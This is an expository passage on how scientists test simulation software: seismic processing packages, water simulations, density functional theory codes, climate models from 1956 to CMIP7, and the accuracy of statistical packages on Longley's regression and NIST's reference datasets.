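Engineers call this sort of checking verification. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), the historian Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues Shrader-Frechette and Belitz objected that many people take the word to mean something stronger. They argued that to verify a model is to show that it is true, and that nobody can do this for a natural system.

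Their reason is that natural systems are *open*. A mathematical proof contains everything it depends on, but a groundwater model depends on how easily water passes through rock at every point. Geologists measure that in only a few places, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's cells, so modelers have to assume the rest. If the model's prediction fails, the fault may be in the theory or in any of these assumptions. If it succeeds, a different model might have succeeded too, or two mistakes might have cancelled out. It is therefore a logical fallacy to conclude that a model is true because its prediction came true.

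Oreskes and colleagues describe how some hydrologists tuned a model to half of their data and "verified" it on the other half. They note that the second comparison was usually unfavourable, so the modellers adjusted the model again, which made the second half part of the tuning. This mattered because the US government was planning to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Its Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

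Engineers mostly replied to the objection that models cannot be proved true by saying that proof was never the goal. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, described ecologists' confusion over validation, which some called essential and others impossible, and argued that a model need only be good enough for its intended use. A model of an aircraft wing, for example, has to predict the lift to within perhaps two per cent at the speeds the aircraft will fly, and a wind tunnel can check that. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, concede part of the objection. They think engineers can verify a program, in their narrower sense of the word, with high confidence, but that validation is still the main bottleneck.

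The reply works for the wing because engineers can test the wing under the conditions that matter. It works much less well for nuclear waste. A small error in the data may make no visible difference over the decades on record but a large one over thousands of years, and the climate or the rock may change as well. Stating a purpose doesn't help if nobody can make observations relevant to it. Oreskes and colleagues are right about such cases, though their conclusion that models are mainly useful for exploring ideas seems too strong for wings.

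When modellers can't remove uncertainty from a simulation, they can measure how much it affects the results. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a test of CovidSim, the Imperial College London simulation that influenced Britain's first lockdown. Peter Coveney of University College London, Wouter Edeling and their colleagues counted 940 parameters in it. They looked closely at 60 and found that 19 dominated the predictions. They then ran the model thousands of times with different plausible values. Three parameters accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of social distancing, and the delay before a suspected case isolates. In one scenario the average death toll was almost double that of the single run in Imperial's well-known report, a difference that no one could have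 seen from that run alone.

### Nine packages and one set of echoes

Another approach is to give several programs the same problem. Oil companies look for oil by sending sound into the ground and recording the echoes, which large programs turn into a picture of the rock. About fifteen companies had written such programs independently, using much the same published mathematics and the same language, Fortran. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), Les Hatton and Andy Roberts gave nine of these programs the same recording and settings and compared the results at successive stages.

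The packages agreed to about six significant figures at the start and only one or two by the end. The disagreement grew by about one per cent for every 4,000 lines of code, far more than rounding could explain. Hatton and Roberts told the companies about obvious flaws. Some were simple slips, such as reading the entry next to the right one in a list, and corrections reduced the differences. The differences were not random, so averaging the nine packages' pictures would not have removed them.

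Nobody knew the true picture, but wherever all nine programs differed, at least eight must have been wrong. The programs were commercial products that companies had used for years, backed by quality-control departments and large sets of test data. Geologists used such pictures to choose where to drill.

### Two liquids or one

Water can stay liquid far below 0 °C if nothing triggers freezing. Some physicists think that very cold water under pressure can be either of two liquids, one denser than the other. Such water freezes too quickly to measure easily, so they turned to simulations.

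In 2011 David Limmer and David Chandler at Berkeley concluded from their simulations that the supposed second liquid was water turning into ice. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton disagreed. In 2014 Jeremy Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues simulated the same model of the water molecule, called ST2, with six different sampling methods. They found two liquids, with ice as a separate and more stable state. The Berkeley group argued that others had mistaken slow freezing for a second liquid, so each group could explain the other's result without giving up its own.

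The dispute ended when the Princeton group examined the Berkeley code. In 2018, Palmer and colleagues reported an error in the step that gives the molecules new velocities before each short run of simulated motion. The velocities had the wrong distribution, so the program wasn't sampling the intended conditions. After they corrected the error, the Berkeley program also produced two liquids.

The experimenters' regress explains why this took seven years. Each side judged the other's program partly by whether it gave the answer they already believed was right. The velocities could be checked without settling that dispute, because physicists know exactly what distribution they should have, whether cold water is one liquid or two. A known-answer test of the velocity step alone could have found the fault in 2011, and so could anyone able to read the code. The agreement among Princeton's six methods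 was good evidence, but all six came from one group, and the Berkeley group could not use that agreement to locate its own mistake.

The correction settled how the ST2 model behaves. Testing whether real water behaves the same way is validation, and laboratory experiments published in 2020 found signs that it does.

### Seventy-one crystals

*Density functional theory* is the most common way to calculate the properties of a solid. Following every electron separately is impossible, so the theory uses the density of the electrons and an approximate formula for how they interact. Dozens of programs do this, using different numerical shortcuts. Some treat all the electrons, while others replace the inner ones with a simplified *pseudopotential*.

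Kurt Lejaeghere and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 programs, with 40 different versions of these short cuts, on crystals of 71 elements. Everyone used the same approximate formula, known as PBE. For each crystal, each program calculated how the energy changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched by up to 6 per cent in volume. The measure of disagreement between two programs, *a* and *b*, was the typical gap between their curves:

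$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.12\,V_0}\int_{0.94V_0}^{1.06V_0}\bigl(E_a(V)-E_b(V)\bigr)^2\,dV}$$

where *V*₀ is the crystal's normal volume and the two curves are lined up at their lowest points.

The best recent methods differed from one another by about one thousandth of an electronvolt per atom, roughly as little as careful experiments do. Several older pseudopotentials did much worse. The comparison therefore showed users which methods to stop using and gave developers a number to improve.

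Pure elements are an easy test, since a pseudopotential that works for metallic iron may fail for rust. In 2024, Emanuele Bosoni and colleagues published a larger comparison covering the first 96 elements in ten crystals each, six of them oxides. They checked two all-electron programs against each other on all 960 crystals, then used the results to find and repair faults in nine methods based on pseudopotentials.

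All the programs used PBE, so the comparison doesn't show that PBE is right. PBE typically predicts crystals that are a few per cent too large. The comparison still helps people who want to improve the theory, because any remaining gap between calculation and experiment is now most likely due to PBE.

### Trust by track record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, turned these habits into a philosophical position, *computational reliabilism*. It borrows from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Formanek accept that simulations are epistemically opaque but argue that scientists may trust one if they have reason to think it reliable. They give four kinds of reason: verification and validation, results that hold up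 when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures with similar programs, and expert judgement.

The usual method for solving linear equations reorders the rows at each step to avoid dividing by small numbers. In the worst case, the numbers can still grow by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n equations, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 equations, which makes the answer worthless. Urschel explains that Matlab, Julia and Python use this method by default because it is fast and specialists believe that the bad cases are extremely rare. Mathematicians are still trying to explain fully why these cases are so rare. Users trust the method because of its record, which is unusually good evidence since anyone can check an answer by putting it back into the equations, as Wilkinson did.

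The main objection is that few simulations can be checked so easily, and a track record counts only the failures that somebody noticed. Hatton's nine packages had years of paying customers and expert approval, and would have done well on several of Durán and Formanek's criteria until someone compared them. A simulation of something that nobody can measure might give plausible answers for years without ever being tested in a way that could show it was wrong.

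Judging a program by its record also requires choosing which record to use. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised it against Goldman's theory in 1998. The team at Imperial adapted CovidSim from a model of pandemic influenza, so one could judge its reliability by the record of the influenza model, of epidemic models in general, or of this program with its March 2020 settings. The first two records may not apply, and the third did not exist when the government needed it. Durán and Formanek's appeal to expert judgement doesn't solve the problem, because the experts have to make the same choice.

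John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argued in 2019 against the view that people may accept a simulation's output by default, much as they accept what a competent speaker tells them. Computational reliabilism is stricter and requires reasons to trust the output first. But scientists who use someone else's program rarely collect those reasons themselves. Most users of density functional theory have never checked a pseudopotential, and before 2016 they had no common table in which to look one up.

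## Climate models, 1956 to today

A climate model simulates the planet's air, and usually its oceans and ice, for decades or centuries of simulated time. The program divides the atmosphere into cells and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It then advances in steps of several minutes, using the laws of motion and heat to calculate what flows between neighbouring cells. The averages over many simulated years are the model's climate.

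Most clouds are much smaller than a grid cell, so the program can't follow them. Modellers use a formula instead. It might put no cloud in a cell whose average humidity is below 80 per cent, then increase the cover steadily to 100 per cent as humidity rises. Nobody can derive the 80 per cent threshold from basic physics, and lowering it to 75 makes the simulated planet cloudier. Rain, turbulence and rising warm air need similar formulas, called *parameterizations*. Edwards (2011), in *History of climate modeling*, calls them the hardest part of the work and a source of "considerable scientific and political controversy".

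### A month of weather in 1956

In 1917 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent six weeks calculating eight hours of European weather by hand. His result for the change in air pressure was about 150 times too large. Meteorologists largely gave up on calculating the weather until they had computers.

In 1956 Norman Phillips of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton published the first computer model of the general circulation, the worldwide pattern of winds. Edwards describes it as two layers of air on a grid of 17 by 16 points, representing an area of 10,000 by 6,000 km. Air that left the eastern edge re-entered at the western edge. Although the computer had only a few kilobytes of memory, the run produced a plausible jet stream and a realistic storm system, according to a history by the American Institute of Physics. It also settled an old argument by showing how large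 eddies carry energy towards the poles.

After about twenty simulated days the winds began to look strange, and by day thirty the model was producing conditions that have never existed on Earth. Phillips first suspected rounding error, but the usual remedies didn't help. *Arakawa's Computation Device* (2003), part of The Discovery of Global Warming, explains what had gone wrong. If grid points are 100 km apart, a wave 133 km long gives the same values at those points as a wave 400 km long. The program therefore treated small waves as large ones and strengthened them a little more at each step.

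Akio Arakawa at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) found a way to write the equations so that the total energy of the wind and its total *enstrophy*, a measure of how much the air swirls, stayed constant from step to step. Some colleagues objected that enstrophy isn't constant in nature. Arakawa answered that the rule was only a device to keep the calculation stable. The method worked, and other laboratories copied it, often along with UCLA's code.

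### Five runs and a sum on paper

In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far anyone could trust the models' forecasts of warming. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They asked how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, a quantity now called *climate sensitivity*.

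Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, started with a calculation that needs no large computer:

$$\Delta T=\frac{\Delta Q}{\lambda}$$

Here Δ*Q* is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms. If nothing changed except the temperature, λ would be about 4 and the warming 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat. This halves λ and doubles the warming to 2 °C. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. With that included, the group put λ at 1.7, give or take 0.8, and the warming between 1.6 and 4.5 °C, with 2.4 °C as a likely value.

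They then compared five runs of full climate models, only one of them published. Syukuro Manabe's group in Princeton had made three, which gave 2 to 3 °C. James Hansen's group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York had made the other two, which gave 3.5 and 3.9 °C.

Charney's group tried to find out why the two models' results differed instead of averaging them. The models used different formulas for how warm, moist air rises. When Hansen's group put Manabe's formula into a version of their own model, much less water vapour and cloud reached high altitudes. Charney's group judged that Hansen's original formula carried moisture too high and Manabe's not high enough. Snow also reached too far towards the equator in one of Hansen's runs and not far enough in two of Manabe's. Hansen's results were therefore probably too warm and Manabe's too cool. Charney's group took 2 °C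 from Manabe and 3.5 °C from Hansen's more realistic run as bounds, then widened them by 0.5 °C below and 1 °C above. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C the most likely value. They called the bounds "at best informed guesses".

The models' agreement with the paper calculation was good evidence, because a programming mistake in a large model couldn't have affected the short sum. It was weaker protection against mistakes in the physics they shared. For instance, neither group's model included the heat that ocean currents carry. Easterbrook, in *A Question from the White House*, notes that agreement alone would have proved little, since all the models could contain the same mistake. It mattered more whether the group could explain the similarities and differences.

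### Same inputs, same format, open archive

Charney's comparison was difficult because the five runs differed in geography, season and ocean as well as in formulas, and any of these could have caused a difference in the results. Climate scientists solved this with the *model intercomparison project*, a planned inter-instrument comparison in which every group runs the same experiment.

Early comparisons of climate models found serious disagreements. Durack, Taylor and colleagues, in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, describe one that began in 1982 and tested only the part of each program that calculates radiation. Given the same cloudless air, the programs differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre, many times the 4 watts from doubling carbon dioxide. Part of such an error cancels when a model calculates only a change, but the result persuaded researchers to collect new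 field measurements. In the late 1980s, another project imposed the same change in sea temperature on 19 versions of atmosphere models and found that they disagreed about warming mainly because their clouds responded differently.

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began in 1990. Every group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 using the same sunlight, carbon dioxide, and observed sea temperatures and sea ice. Many of the models had never simulated more than a single year before. Groups also had to deliver their results in a standard format (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020, *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*), so one analyst could examine all the models with the same program. Twenty-six teams set out to find and explain the models' errors.

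AMIP was an easy test in one respect, because the observed sea temperatures kept each simulation close to reality. A forecast of warming needs a model that calculates the ocean too. In the mid-1990s the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) began comparing such models. Easterbrook's talk *Models, Data, and Wisdom* lists how it grew:

| Phase | Centres | Models | Experiments | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
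| CMIP1 | 16 | 19 | 1 | 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP2 | 18 | 24 | 2 | 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP3 | 15 | 21 | 12 | 36 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 31 | 59 | 110 | 3.3 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 49 | 109 | 305 | 50 petabytes |

The organisers skipped the number four to match the numbering of the reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

The first phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project tested whether coupled models could hold today's climate steady, and many could do so only with artificial corrections. The second raised carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year in every model, which showed how differently the models warmed under identical conditions. The third added simulations of the twentieth century that people could check against thermometer records. It also opened the archive to everyone, whereas only a few groups had been able to analyse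 the earlier data.

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that opening the archive widened the gap between people who build models and people who use their output. Many users now treat the models as black boxes, and these users' papers seldom help anyone improve a model. That complaint seems fair, but a closed archive would have left the model builders to find the faults themselves.

These comparisons don't aim at exact reproduction, because simulated weather is chaotic and a tiny change in the computer's arithmetic can produce different storms. Mayernik (2021), in *Credibility via Coupling*, reports that modellers at a 2020 workshop quickly dismissed bit-for-bit agreement as not worth the trouble. They wanted to know whether the same phenomena and long-term trends appear each time.

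### Flux adjustment

Many early coupled models needed artificial corrections called *flux adjustments*. Suppose an ocean model stays at the observed temperature only if it loses 60 watts per square metre at some spot, but the atmosphere model above removes only 50. Once modellers join the two, that spot keeps gaining 10 watts per square metre, and the simulated climate drifts even though carbon dioxide has not changed. Modellers stopped the drift by subtracting the extra 10 watts throughout the simulation. They corrected the flow of fresh water in the same way.

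Critics pointed out that some of these corrections came to tens of watts per square metre, far more than the effect the models were meant to estimate. The corrections also had no physical cause, so there was no reason to expect those that worked for today's climate to work for a warmer one. A steady simulation of the present was weak evidence for such a model, because the modellers had forced the simulation to be steady.

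Durack and colleagues report that by CMIP3, most models no longer needed flux adjustment. Finer grids and better formulas for ocean mixing had brought the simulated ocean and atmosphere into closer agreement. This raised confidence because the corrections had kept the models from drifting, and most models now stayed stable without them. Models with and without the corrections also gave broadly similar warming, so the earlier forecasts had probably not depended on the corrections.

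### Tuning to a known answer

Modellers have to choose values for the uncertain numbers in their parameterizations, and they already know how much the planet warmed in the twentieth century. A model that reproduces the warming may therefore do so because somebody adjusted it until it did. Charney and colleagues warned in 1979 that adjusting the cloud formulas to match today's climate did not guarantee the right response to more carbon dioxide.

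The formula Δ*T* = Δ*Q*/λ, in which warming equals net heating divided by λ, shows how a model can get the past right and the future wrong. If we ignore the delay caused by the oceans, a model with λ = 2 and a net heating of 2 watts per square metre gives 1 °C of past warming. So does a model with λ = 1.25 whose builders assumed that pollution reflected more sunlight, leaving a net heating of only 1.25 watts. But when carbon dioxide doubles, adding about 4 watts, the first model warms by 2 °C and the second by 3.2 °C. Jeffrey Kiehl found in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (2007) that, among real models, the more sensitive ones tended to have less net heating.

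Some groups openly tune their models to match past warming. Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology did so because the previous version of their model warmed too much. In *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match With Instrumental Record Warming by Lowering Its Climate Sensitivity* (2020), they describe changing its cloud formulas to lower its sensitivity from 3.5 to about 3 °C. They also report a survey in which 35 per cent of modellers rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30 per cent would not consider it at all.

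Modellers reply that they mostly tune to other things, above all the balance between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends out. The survey shows that this defence holds for some models but not others. It also weakens a well-known IPCC comparison, reproduced by Edwards, in which 58 runs by 14 models followed the observed warming when they included human influences, while 19 runs by five models without those influences fell well below it after about 1960. If modellers tuned some of these models with human influences included, it isn't surprising that those models fail to match the warming without them.

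The better reply to complaints about tuning is that models predicted patterns nobody could get by adjusting the global average. Models from the 1960s onwards showed that carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Charney's five runs all showed the most warming near the poles. Observers later found both patterns, although the Arctic has warmed faster than in most models.

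### A hundred models, or about ten

Agreement among the 109 CMIP6 models is less impressive than it would be if the models were separate. Edwards's family tree of atmosphere models shows that nearly every new group after the mid-1960s started from some version of another group's model. Researchers took code with them when they changed jobs. Hansen's model, one of the two that Charney's group compared, used Arakawa's method.

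Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, measured how similar the errors were in 24 models from CMIP3. They found that the models counted as only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones. With *n* = 24 and *m* = 8, the formula for the effective number gives the average correlation between the models' errors:

$$8=\frac{24}{1+23r},\qquad r\approx 0.087$$

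So a correlation of less than a tenth is enough to cut the effective number of independent models by two-thirds. If the 109 models in CMIP6 were equally correlated, they would count as 109 / (1 + 108 × 0.087), or about 10.5, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 11.5. The true figure may well be lower, since many of the 109 are variants from the same centre.

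Related climate models are not complete copies of one another. Groups replace old parts, and their models often differ most in their cloud formulas, which cause most of the disagreement about warming. The case for warming also never rested on counting models, as Charney's paper calculation shows. But the spread of the models is not a sound measure of the forecast's uncertainty, although it is commonly read that way. Any group that meets the requirements can take part, so nobody chose the models to cover the possibilities evenly.

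### The models that ran hot

In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Mark Zelinka and colleagues (2020) found sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in 27 models from the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Ten exceeded 4.5 °C, the top of Charney's range. Sensitivities were higher than in the previous generation of models mainly because low clouds outside the tropics thinned or disappeared more readily as the simulated planet warmed.

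The IPCC could judge these models against a separate estimate of climate sensitivity. For its 2021 report, it based that estimate on the physics of individual processes, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. It put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

The IPCC's assessors then adjusted the forecasts instead of taking a plain average of the models. Models that had warmed fastest in recent decades generally also warmed most later in the century. Several research groups used this relation and the observed warming to work out which futures were plausible, and this gave the hot models much less influence. The assessors combined these results with a simple model set to the IPCC's own range of climate sensitivity. For the highest emissions, they reported 4.4 °C of warming by the end of the century (range 3.3 to 5.7 °C), less than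 the models' plain average.

Weighting models by how well they match past warming rewards those whose builders tuned them to it. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026), which weights 37 CMIP6 models by their fit to observed temperatures, faces the same difficulty. A test on a climate that the builders hadn't used is more informative. Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran one of the hot models, CESM2 from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, under the conditions of the last ice age. The simulated planet was far colder than the geological evidence supports. In 2022 they traced much of the fault to the treatment of ice in clouds, including an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals. Corrections lowered the model's sensitivity from above 5 °C to about 4 °C.

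In November 2026 modelling groups were submitting results for the seventh phase, CMIP7, to the open archive, and EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) describes a meeting that month on results already there or on the way. According to Ziehn (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, groups will, where possible, give a model the emissions and let it calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. Earlier scenarios usually specified that amount in advance, which hid the uncertainty in how much the land and oceans absorb. CLIVAR, an international ocean and climate research programme, plans a workshop in January 2027 to compare the new models with past warming, two months before a deadline for the next IPCC report.

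### Scoring old forecasts

Forecasts test a climate model against temperatures it could not have been tuned to match. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 forecasts of global warming, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures later observed. In ten of the forecasts, the rate of warming matched the observations within the uncertainties.

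A forecast can also fail because its author guessed wrongly about emissions, even if the climate model is sound. Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compared the warming per unit of added heating. By that measure, 14 of the 17 forecasts were consistent with the observations. Hansen's middle scenario of 1988 warmed about 50 per cent too fast, largely because he had assumed more methane and more ozone-depleting gases than people went on to release. His model did well on the second test, which allowed for that difference.

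The second test gives a modeller an excuse for a wrong forecast, but anybody can check the excuse because stations measure these gases directly. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes applied similar tests to forecasts that the oil company's own scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. Exxon's scientists had no obvious reason to exaggerate the warming. A good score doesn't contradict Oreskes's 1994 argument that nobody can prove a model of an open system true.

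Global average temperature is one of the easier things to forecast. Most models simulated warming in the eastern tropical Pacific over recent decades, while observers recorded little warming or even cooling there. That pattern affects rainfall on several continents, so the models' good scores on global temperature don't carry over to regional forecasts.

### When the measurements were wrong

All of these tests rely on temperature records, and for years one record seemed to count strongly against the models. Oxygen in the air gives off microwaves whose strength depends on its temperature, and US weather satellites have measured them since late 1978. In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy used these measurements to build a global record. Through the 1990s it showed little or no warming in the lower atmosphere, where the models predicted at least as much warming as at the surface. Weather balloon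 data appeared to match the satellite record.

The satellite temperature record combines measurements from a series of satellites whose orbits change with age. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of Remote Sensing Systems, a company in California, showed that the satellites were slowly losing height, which changed their viewing angle and created a false cooling. Analysts also have to correct for drift in the time of day when a satellite passes over each place. A satellite that at first passes over in the early afternoon may do so in the early evening some years later, when the air above the land is cooler.

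Carl Mears and Wentz built their own record from the same satellites. In *The Effect of Diurnal Correction on Satellite-Derived Lower Tropospheric Temperature* (2005), they reported that Christy and Spencer's correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Christy and Spencer accepted this and raised their warming trend by 40 per cent, from 0.088 to 0.123 °C per decade. In the same year, another group showed that sunlight had warmed the sensors on older balloons. As makers improved the shielding, daytime readings fell, which looked like a cooling trend. The satellites and the balloons had agreed partly because unrelated faults pushed both records in the same direction.

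Mears and Wentz had estimated the daily temperature cycle from a climate model, so their record wasn't fully independent of the models it supported. But the older record did contain a mistake, as the group that produced it acknowledged. Mears and Wentz's record still shows more warming than the other group's.

Surface records had similar problems. In 2008 David Thompson and colleagues drew attention to a sudden drop of about 0.3 °C in 1945 that did not appear in the land station records. The cause was a shift from American to British ships as the main source of sea temperatures. American crews mostly measured water at the engine intake, while British crews hauled it up in buckets, where it cooled before they read the thermometer.

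### Counting bugs and rebuilding the record

Easterbrook, a computer scientist who had led research on software checking at NASA, visited climate laboratories expecting to teach them better engineering, but he found little to teach. At the UK Met Office, the climate model uses the same code as the daily weather forecast, so forecasters test much of it against the real weather every day.

In *Assessing climate model software quality*, Jon Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012) counted the faults that developers had reported or fixed in three climate models. All three had far fewer faults per thousand lines of code than well-known open-source programs of similar size. This is reassuring, but the method counts only the faults that somebody noticed, and it doesn't treat a wrong cloud formula as a fault. Easterbrook also lists less flattering possible explanations for the low counts, such as scientists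 tolerating poor code as long as it doesn't affect their results. Laboratories catch some of the errors this method misses by testing the code on problems with known solutions, such as simple waves, and by checking that an interrupted run gives the same numbers as an uninterrupted one.

In November 2009 somebody published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which maintains a widely used record of land temperatures. Critics said the emails showed that the unit's scientists had manipulated the record and hidden the data. The university set up an inquiry under Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant.

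Besides interviewing people, the inquiry's members downloaded weather station readings from public archives and wrote their own program to combine them, without help from the unit. The work took less than two days, and the result closely matched the unit's record. This was a stronger test than rerunning the unit's own code, which would have repeated any mistakes in it. But it couldn't reveal faults in the station readings, because both records relied on them.

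The report of July 2010 found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty, but it criticised them for failing to be open and called one graph made for a 1999 publication misleading. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had doubted the existing temperature records, soon built another using many more stations and a different statistical method. It showed nearly the same warming, and he said publicly that he had changed his mind.

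## Statistical packages, 1967 to today

Few researchers who use a statistics package have ever checked its arithmetic. In 1967 James Longley of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tested a range of programs on a *regression*, a calculation that estimates how an outcome changes with each of several factors while the others stay the same. The outcome was total US employment in each year from 1947 to 1962. The six factors were a price index, national output, unemployment, the size of the armed forces, the population aged 14 and over, and the year. Longley worked out the answer on a desk calculator and then ran the same numbers through the programs. Their results disagreed with one another, and some were wrong from the first digit.

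The problem is hard because most of the factors rose together. The correlation between output and the year is 0.995, so a program has to separate their effects using the small part of each that doesn't follow the other, and rounding can easily destroy that part.

### The desk-calculator formula

The same loss occurs in a much smaller calculation. The *variance* measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. For 10,001, 10,002 and 10,003, the mean is 10,002 and the differences from it are −1, 0 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 2, and dividing by one less than the number of observations gives a variance of 1.

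People with desk calculators preferred another formula, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic and lets the user enter each number only once:

$$s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\left(\sum x^2-\frac{(\sum x)^2}{n}\right)$$

A desk calculator usually kept every digit of a product, so the formula was safe there. A computer that keeps eight digits has to round at each step:

| Step | Exact | Eight digits |
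|---|---|---|
| 10,001² | 100,020,001 | 100,020,000 |
| 10,002² | 100,040,004 | 100,040,000 |
| 10,003² | 100,060,009 | 100,060,010 |
| Sum of the squares | 300,120,014 | 300,120,010 |
| Square of the sum, 30,006² | 900,360,036 | 900,360,040 |
| The same, divided by 3 | 300,120,012 | 300,120,010 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 0 |

The variance depends entirely on the ninth digit, which the computer has dropped. Subtracting the mean first avoids this, because the computer then squares −1, 0 and 1 instead of numbers in the ten thousands. In 1962 B. P. Welford published a way to compute the variance in a single pass, updating the mean and the sum of squared distances from it as each number arrives. For these three numbers the sum goes from 0 to 0.5 to 2, and the variance is again 1.

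Many packages kept the old formula anyway. Wilkinson and Dallal (1977), in *Accuracy of Sample Moments Calculations among Widely Used Statistical Programs*, gave three awkward observations to four popular packages, BMDP, SPSS, DATATEXT and OSIRIS, and compared the means, standard deviations and correlations. (This is Leland Wilkinson, not the James Wilkinson who worked on rounding error.) Only BMDP avoided serious errors. SPSS also gave inaccurate statistics for a real data set of 848 observations. Wilkinson and Dallal found the desk-calculator method in most of the packages and advised against using it on machines that keep few digits.

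Heinzl (1991), in *An assessment of the accuracy of the least squares procedures*, ran Longley's data through several regression packages and found that subtracting each variable's mean beforehand could make the answers much more accurate.

### An exact answer to inexact figures

Beaton, Rubin and Barone (1972), in *The Acceptability of Regression Solutions*, argued that the accurate answer to Longley's problem is probably unreasonable. The government had rounded its figures before publishing them, so many slightly different sets of unrounded figures would have produced the same table. Because the factors are so closely related, those sets can lead to very different coefficients. The exact solution for the published figures is only one of the possible solutions and may not be typical of them.

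The coefficient for national output in Longley's 1967 regression looks odd. It implies that, with the other five factors held constant, an extra billion dollars of output went with about 36,000 fewer jobs. Computing that number to twelve digits would reveal little about employment. Beaton and his colleagues proposed an index to warn users when a problem is this unstable, and concluded that people should care about accurate computation only in proportion to the accuracy of their data.

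They were right about Longley's regression, but their objection doesn't excuse the zero in the variance example. If each of the three numbers could be off by 0.1, the true variance would still lie between about 0.8 and 1.2, so the data are good enough to give a useful answer and the error comes from the program alone. Users also need accurate arithmetic to discover that a problem is unstable. The natural way to check is to change the data slightly and see how far the coefficients move, but if the program adds large errors of its own, users can't tell how much of the movement came from the data.

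### Answers to 500 digits

According to the political scientist Michael McDonald, similar complaints returned about every ten years after Longley, with each new generation of software. Critics had no easily accessible collection of test problems with known answers until August 1997, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put one on the web. NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* has 58 data sets with certified answers for four kinds of calculation: summary statistics, linear regression, nonlinear regression and analysis of variance, which compares the averages of several groups. Some of the data are real, including Longley's, and others are artificial data that statisticians designed to be hard for a computer.

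For the linear problems, NIST's staff wrote simple programs and carried 500 digits through every step. With that many digits, even a clumsy formula gives the right answer. Anyone with suitable software can repeat the work, so users don't have to trust a secret method, as microscopists had to with Nobert's ruled plates. Nonlinear regression has no exact formula, so a program has to start from a guess and improve it. For these problems, NIST certified the best solutions available after at least two algorithms and two packages had confirmed them.

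Testers usually score a package by roughly how many digits it gets right:

$$-\log_{10}\frac{|\text{computed}-\text{certified}|}{|\text{certified}|}$$

One of the data sets contains a hundred measurements of the speed of light that Albert Michelson made in 1879. The developers of the econometrics package SHAZAM published the standard deviation it computed from them, 0.0790105478190507, beside the certified value, 0.0790105478190518. The difference is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the certified value, which gives a score of 13.9 digits.

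A lower score doesn't always mean a worse program. Another of the sets has 1,001 numbers close to ten million, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Computers normally store about 16 digits, and the part of each number before the decimal point uses eight of them, so only about eight digits of the spread survive. NIST's *Univariate Summary Statistics* calls this loss *cancellation error*. Stata (2023), which publishes its own results, reports 8.3 correct digits for this standard deviation and 12.1 for Longley's regression.

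NIST's tests have faults too. On three of the analysis-of-variance sets, Stata's makers know of no package that stores numbers in the ordinary way and has matched the certified answer to more than 4.6 digits. The data include values such as 1,000,000,000,000.4, which a computer stores as 1,000,000,000,000.40002441. The certified answers are for the exact values, so a package can calculate correctly from the stored values and still score poorly. When Stata's staff multiplied the data by ten, so that every value was a whole number the computer could store exactly, the score rose to 15 digits.

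### McCullough's tests

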